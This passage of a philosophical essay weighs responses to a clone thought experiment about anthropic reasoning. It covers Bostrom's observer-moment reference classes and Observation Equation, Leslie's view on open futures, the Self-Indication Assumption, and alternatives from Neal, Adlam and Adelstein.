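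Thomas is less satisfied with what his account implies about duplicates. Suppose Joe's clones would wake with his memories, in front of a device that looked unused. Joe's evidence would then fit all of them, so he should be almost certain that the digit will not be zero. Even one such clone would lower his credence in a zero from 10% to about 5%. In a very large universe, we may have duplicates too. Thomas accepts that our credences should favour worlds with more of them, but says this makes no difference to an ordinary coin toss, so long as the expected number of duplicates doesn't depend on how the coin lands.

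### Leslie and the open future

John Leslie objects that SSA needs a future that is as good as settled. Bostrom's appeal to a deterministic world doesn't answer this objection in Joe's case, because Joe's device is indeterministic. One could replace it with a deterministic device that behaves like a fair ten-sided die, since Thomas allows such devices to have chances in a deterministic world. Leslie's objection would then no longer apply, and SSA would still conflict with a known 10% chance. But this different case wouldn't show that Leslie is wrong about the original.

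Elsewhere Bostrom describes Leslie as willing to accept odd results from self-sampling. In the example, somebody randomly divides a hundred women into groups of ninety-five and five, and a coin toss decides which is called the Heads group. Leslie held that the women and an outsider should reach very different probabilities, and that seeming paradoxical was no reason to reject this result. The two reports are compatible because, in this example, all the women already exist and the coin has landed, so nothing relevant is still undecided.

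Leslie's own summaries support this reading. *Risking human extinction* (Leslie 1999) speaks of accepting the Doomsday argument "even in a weakened form", and *Infinitely long afterlives and the doomsday argument* (Leslie 2008) suggests that such reasoning may not support a strongly pessimistic conclusion in a non-deterministic world. Northcott notes that Leslie expects some shift in probability even then. So Leslie might let Joe's credence rise somewhat above 10%, but it is unclear how far. If the remaining shift came only from doubt about whether the future is really open, Joe's credence would not rise, because he has no such doubt.

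A small change to the story makes Leslie's position look less attractive. Suppose the device prints its digit inside a sealed box at noon, and the cloning machine doesn't respond until one o'clock. On Leslie's view, Joe's credence in a zero should be at or near 10% at 11:55, when the digit is still undetermined. By 12:05 the digit is settled, so SSA should apply in full and raise his credence to 99.91%, even though he has learned only that the device has run, as he knew it would. Joe's credence is the same at both times on Bostrom's view (99.91%) and on Thomas's (10%).

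## How can Joe's conclusion be avoided, and at what cost?

Bostrom does not think Joe has to be nearly certain of a zero. In *Observation Selection Theory*, the tenth chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, he changes both what SSA samples and the class it samples from, which brings Joe's credence back to 10%. The drawback is that people can then learn their place in the world without revising their credences as Bayes's theorem seems to require.

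### From observers to observer-moments

An observer-moment is a brief time-segment of an observer. The Strong Self-Sampling Assumption (SSSA) is the rule that one should reason as if one's present observer-moment were a random sample from all the observer-moments in its reference class. Bostrom introduces it with the example of Mr. Amnesiac, the only observer who ever exists, who spends two hours in Room 1 and then one hour in Room 2. He cannot retain memories, but posters in both rooms explain his situation. SSA doesn't help him work out which room he is in, because he already knows which observer he is. Under SSSA, he should be two-thirds confident that he is in Room 1, because two-thirds of his observer-moments are there.

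SSSA by itself barely changes Joe's conclusion. If all observer-moments belong to one universal reference class, his credence depends on the number of moments rather than the number of people, so the clones' lifespans matter. If each clone lived a tenth as long as Joe, his credence in a zero would fall only from 99.91% to 99.1%. Ćirković remarks that SSSA leaves the essential conclusion of the Doomsday argument unchanged, and he is right if the reference class is universal.

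But SSSA also allows one person to belong to different reference classes at different times. Bostrom uses this to escape the paradoxes, and shows how with a new version of the Incubator thought experiment.

### The bearded observers

A machine tosses a fair coin in an empty world. On heads it creates two observers in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. On tails it creates only the black-bearded one. The observers know all this. They spend an hour in darkness, unable to see their beards, then an hour with the lights on and a mirror.

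If we count one moment per observer per hour, heads gives four moments and tails gives two. In either world, only one moment belongs to someone who knows he has a black beard. With a universal reference class, the probability of being that moment is 1/4 on heads and 1/2 on tails, so the observer who sees a black beard should have a credence of 1/3 in heads. The same shift towards smaller populations causes Joe's trouble.

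Bostrom's alternative puts the moments in darkness in one class, the moment when an observer knows his beard is black in a second, and the moment when an observer knows his beard is white in a third. The black-bearded observer in the light is then the only member of his class whichever way the coin fell. His evidence has probability 1 on both hypotheses, so his credence in heads is 1/2. The observers in darkness also have a credence of 1/2, and the white-bearded observer is certain of heads. Bostrom argues that the division isn't arbitrary, because observers in the three classes have different information about the coin.

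### The Observation Equation

Bostrom turns this into a general rule, the Observation Equation. If α is the observer-moment doing the reasoning, h a hypothesis and e the evidence, then

P_α(h | e) = (1/γ) × Σ P_α(w_σ) / |Ω_σ ∩ Ω(w_σ)|, summed over every σ in Ω_h ∩ Ω_e

Here Ω_h and Ω_e are the sets of possible observer-moments of which h and e are true, respectively. For each such moment σ, w_σ is the possible world that contains it, P_α(w_σ) is the prior probability of that world, Ω_σ is the reference class of σ, and Ω(w_σ) is the set of all moments in that world. Vertical bars denote the number of members in a set. The constant γ is the same sum taken over all of Ω_e, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

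In words, we divide each world's prior probability equally among the members of the reference class in that world. We then add up the shares of the moments that fit the evidence, and find what fraction of the total belongs to moments for which the hypothesis is true. (In a later presentation, Bostrom (2005) puts Ω_α in the denominator instead of Ω_σ. The two versions agree about Joe, because every moment that fits his evidence is in his own class.)

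For Joe, h is the proposition that the device prints a zero, and e is his evidence just before he runs the device. With the universal reference class and one moment per observer, the equation reduces to the original calculation and gives 99.91%.

Now put Joe's moment before the run in a different class from the clones' moments. The class has one member whatever the digit is:

P(zero | e) = (0.1/1) / (0.1/1 + 0.9/1) = 0.1

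The conflict with the Principal Principle also disappears. Joe still has indexical information, but it is equally probable whatever the digit is, so he has no reason to let his credence differ from the chance.

### How narrow can the class be?

The narrowest possible reference class contains only moments that a person cannot tell apart from their own. With this minimal class, Joe's probability is 10%, the probability in the bearded case is 1/2, and we don't have to judge which differences between moments matter. Bostrom rejects it because SSA would then no longer let cosmologists use observations to test theories of a very large universe.

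In *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, Bostrom (2002) compares two such theories. One puts the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at 2.7 kelvin, the value we observe, and the other at 3.1. Both imply that somebody observes 2.7, but on the second theory those observers are deluded or live in very unusual places, and some may be brains that black holes have emitted by chance. Our observation should therefore favour the first theory.

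If the reference class is minimal, containing only the moments that share our evidence, that evidence can't favor either theory over the other. When a world has n such moments, each gets 1/n of the world's prior probability, so together they get all of it. Our evidence then counts only against worlds where nobody has it. Since both theories imply that somebody does, the ratio of their probabilities never changes.

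Bostrom makes the same point with a case called Blackbeards and Whitebeards. A fair coin is tossed, and three people exist whichever way it lands. On heads, two have black beards and one has a white beard. On tails, one has a black beard and two have white beards. Everyone can see his own beard. If yours is black, your credence in heads should be 2/3, but the minimal class leaves it at 1/2. To get 2/3, the class must include people whose beards you know to be a different colour from yours.

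So the reference class must be wider than the minimal one and, for anyone who rejects Joe's conclusion, narrower than the universal one. In the book's last chapter, *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, Bostrom shows that cosmology needs a class only slightly wider than the minimal one. Suppose the class includes people who measure 2.6 or 2.8 kelvin as well as those who measure 2.7. If the true value is 2.7, nearly everyone in the class measures 2.7. If it is 3.1, everyone in the class is misled, and their errors are spread roughly evenly, so only about a third measure 2.7. Their other experiences also vary, which makes the real evidence much stronger than this factor of three.

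A reference class slightly wider than the minimal one can leave out the clones, who know that the cloning machine ran. Joe can then keep his 10% estimate without giving up inferences in cosmology. To reach 99.91%, he needs a class that includes people whose situation is very different from his. Bostrom treats this need for a special choice of class as a general sign of weakness in the paradoxical inferences, since a rigorous inference works with almost any reasonable class.

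Bostrom doubts that any single reference class between the two limits is the correct one. He argues that reasonable people can start with different prior probabilities for ordinary hypotheses, and that they may likewise disagree about reference classes. He also allows anyone willing to accept Joe's conclusion to keep the universal class. Two Joes who agree about all the physics could therefore have credences of 10% and 99.91% without either being irrational. This allows a lot of disagreement between people who both know the exact chance.

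### What the remedy does to learning

In the bearded case, an observer in darkness can work out his credence in heads given that his beard is black. Under both of Bostrom's schemes it is 1/3, because a black beard is certain on tails and has a probability of 1/2 on heads. But when the lights come on and he sees a black beard, his credence in heads is 1/2.

This discrepancy would cost him money if he bet at his own odds and cared only about his own winnings. In darkness, he would accept 1/3 for a ticket that pays 1 if the coin fell heads, with the sale cancelled if his beard is white. Once he saw a black beard, he would pay 1/2 to buy the ticket back. There is a black-bearded observer whichever way the coin fell, so a bookmaker who offered both trades to everyone would be certain to gain 1/6.

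Learning his beard color could also raise his credence in heads but could not lower it. A white beard would raise it from 1/2 to 1, and a black beard would leave it at 1/2. In darkness he gives a black beard a probability of 3/4, so he expects his later credence to average 5/8, although it is now 1/2. In the original Incubator, Bostrom treated this kind of imbalance as an inconsistency.

Bostrom argues that the observer both loses and gains information when the light comes on. In darkness he knew "this observer-moment is in the first hour" and "this observer-moment is ignorant of its beard colour". Neither is true in the light. His new evidence is therefore not his old evidence plus the colour of his beard, so he need not adopt the credence he would have reached by adding the colour to what he knew before. Bostrom claims only that this makes it permissible to use different reference classes,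 not that it requires doing so.

However, the relevant information that the observer loses cannot be that he is in the first hour. Suppose the second hour begins but the lights stay off. He knows that he is no longer in the first hour, yet his credence in heads, given a black beard, is still 1/3. It changes only when he looks in the mirror. The relevant information must be that he does not know his beard colour, and people lose information of that kind whenever they learn anything.

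The remedy departs from ordinary updating only when people learn which of several positions they occupy, so it does not undermine all learning from evidence. Suppose a lone observer knows that a lamp will probably shine red if a coin falls heads and green if it falls tails. Under the Observation Equation, he should update on the colour in the usual way, even if seeing it changes his class, because the lamp's colour differs between possible worlds and each contains one observer.

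### Are the classes made to order?

A reader could easily suspect that Bostrom chooses reference classes to produce the answers he wants. SSA was supposed to guide our beliefs about such cases, but it can't do so independently if we choose the class by first deciding what to believe. Bostrom says openly that the implausibility of Joe's conclusion is a reason to reject the view that the universal class is the only rational choice.

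The two beard cases make the suspicion hard to dismiss. In Blackbeards and Whitebeards, people who have seen different beards have to share a reference class, but in the Incubator they have to be in separate ones, because otherwise the black-bearded observer's credence in heads would be 1/3 again. Bostrom can point out that the white-bearded observer in the Incubator can deduce how the coin fell, whereas nobody can in Blackbeards and Whitebeards. He suggests that people who know the answer may not be applying the same rule as people who have to guess, and that we might look for the rule that would make the largest expected fraction of its users right. He admits that it is hard to say when two people are following the same rule, and that we would need credences to work out which rule does best.

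Excluding people who can deduce the digit from Joe's reference class can make his credence awkwardly sensitive to a negligible fault in his cloning machine. Suppose the machine has a one-in-a-billion chance of running by mistake after a zero. The clones can then no longer be quite certain that the digit wasn't zero. If that puts them in Joe's class, his credence in a zero jumps from 10% to 99.91%.

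Joe can avoid this conclusion by putting people who don't yet know whether the machine ran in a different reference class from people who do. His probability then stays at 10% with or without the fault, and the separation seems natural. But it doesn't help in the bearded Incubator, where both observers have looked in the mirror, so it is easier to defend for Joe than for the case that introduces it.

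### The Self-Indication Assumption

The best-known rival keeps the universal class and ordinary updating. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) tells Joe to favour hypotheses with more observers in proportion to their number, before he takes his birth rank into account. It multiplies the weight of the digits that lead to cloning by 10,001. Being first then divides that weight by 10,001:

P(zero | Joe is first) = (0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 10,001 × 1/10,001) = 0.1

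The cancellation is exact for any number of clones. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, defends SIA by comparing two experiments. In the first, you are in a large pool of volunteers. The experimenter tosses a fair coin, picks ten people at random on heads or a thousand on tails, and puts them in numbered rooms. If she picks you, you should be 99% confident of tails, because you were a hundred times more likely to be picked on tails. If you then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, your credence in heads returns to 1/2. In the second experiment, she has promised to include you either way. Your credence in heads starts at 1/2, and learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms raises it to 99%.

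SSA treats your existence like a place you were promised, while SIA treats it like a place you got at random. Olum prefers the second comparison because the experimenter cannot promise everybody a place, whereas everybody who exists can reason about their existence in the same way.

He also imagines an experimenter who fills the first ten rooms before tossing an indeterministic coin, and fills the rest only if it lands tails. She cannot give you an equal chance of being in each of the thousand rooms if it lands tails, because she has to decide whether to put you in the first ten before she knows the result. Likewise, no lottery could have drawn Joe at random from a population whose size depended on a digit not yet determined. Bostrom can reply that SSA never assumed a real lottery, but the comparison with a random draw is then harder to understand.

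Bostrom's main objection to SIA is the case of the Presumptuous Philosopher. Physicists have two equally well-supported theories of the universe, one with 200 billion observers and the other with 200 trillion. They are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them, but a philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes the larger theory a thousand times more probable. (The 2005 text has "about a billion times", but its figures give a thousand.) SIA also makes it certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers if there is any chance that it does.

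These are serious problems, but a philosopher who used the Doomsday argument to break a tie between two theories about how many people will live after us would be just as presumptuous. Joe's confidence is arguably worse than either philosopher's, because he goes against a chance he knows, while they only break a tie.

The three approaches differ as follows about Joe and someone who knows the setup but not whether he is Joe or a clone. SIA gives the same two figures as Thomas's rule about chance.

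| Rule | Credence in a zero if he knows he is Joe | Credence in a zero if he doesn't know who he is |
|---|---|---|
| SSA with the universal class | 99.91% | 10% |
| SSSA with Bostrom's relative classes | 10% | 10% |
| SIA | 10% | about 1 in 90,000 |

By Bayes's theorem, the odds in the middle column should be 10,001 times those in the last column. SSA and SIA both satisfy this requirement. Bostrom's remedy drops it, which lets the probability be 10% in both columns.

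### Doing without reference classes

The statistician Radford Neal proposed full non-indexical conditioning, which avoids reference classes altogether. You update on everything you know, including that somebody exists with exactly your memories, but you do not treat yourself as a sample from any group. Somebody with Joe's memories exists before the run whatever theQRNG's digit turns out to be, and the clones have different memories. Joe's evidence is equally probable whichever digit comes up, so his credence in a zero is 10%.

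Neal's rule usually agrees with SIA and shares much of its preference for populous universes, because a larger population makes it more likely that somebody will have your exact memories. In a universe so large that somebody is certain to have those memories, the rule has the same problem as the minimal class, because the evidence no longer distinguishes between theories.

In *Against Self-Location*, the philosopher of physics Emily Adlam argues that there is never a rationally compelling way to assign credences that concern only one's own position. If she is right, Joe need not assign a probability of 1/10,001 to being first, and the argument against his 10% lacks a premise it needs. But her view would also cast doubt on SSA's support from cosmology, and she accepts that it may undermine some reasoning about very large worlds.

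### Is SIA the only way out?

Adelstein argues in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* that every view except SIA must accept conclusions like Joe's. His reason is that being early must count as evidence for a sparse world unless a populous world is more likely to contain you. He compares this to finding yourself in a yellow room, which is evidence for whichever of two hypotheses made a yellow room more likely.

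He considers the reply that future people are outside one's reference class, but finds it "strangely parochial" and thinks it merely ignores the evidence. To show this, he imagines an Adam who doesn't know that he is the first human or what year it is. This Adam wonders whether the first human has no descendants or enough to bring the total to 10 billion people. If Adam rejects SIA and starts with even odds, learning that he is the first human should make him almost certain that he will have no descendants.

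The argument works against anyone who updates in the ordinary way, but it doesn't refute Bostrom, who denies that Adam must reach his new credence by adding "I am the first human" to what he knew before. On Bostrom's view, Adam's reference class changes when he learns who he is, and he can return to the biological odds. Adelstein's case does rule out the reply that Adam and Joe have always known their positions, since it is easy to describe versions of them who haven't.

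Most people will find it harder to give up ordinary updating than to give up the universal class. But giving up ordinary updating is less of a problem for the original Joe than for the ignorant Adam. Joe was never ignorant of who he was, so he never had a credence that he then failed to update, and no bookmaker could have traded with him in that state. He has to break the rule only relative to credences he would have had if he had been ignorant.
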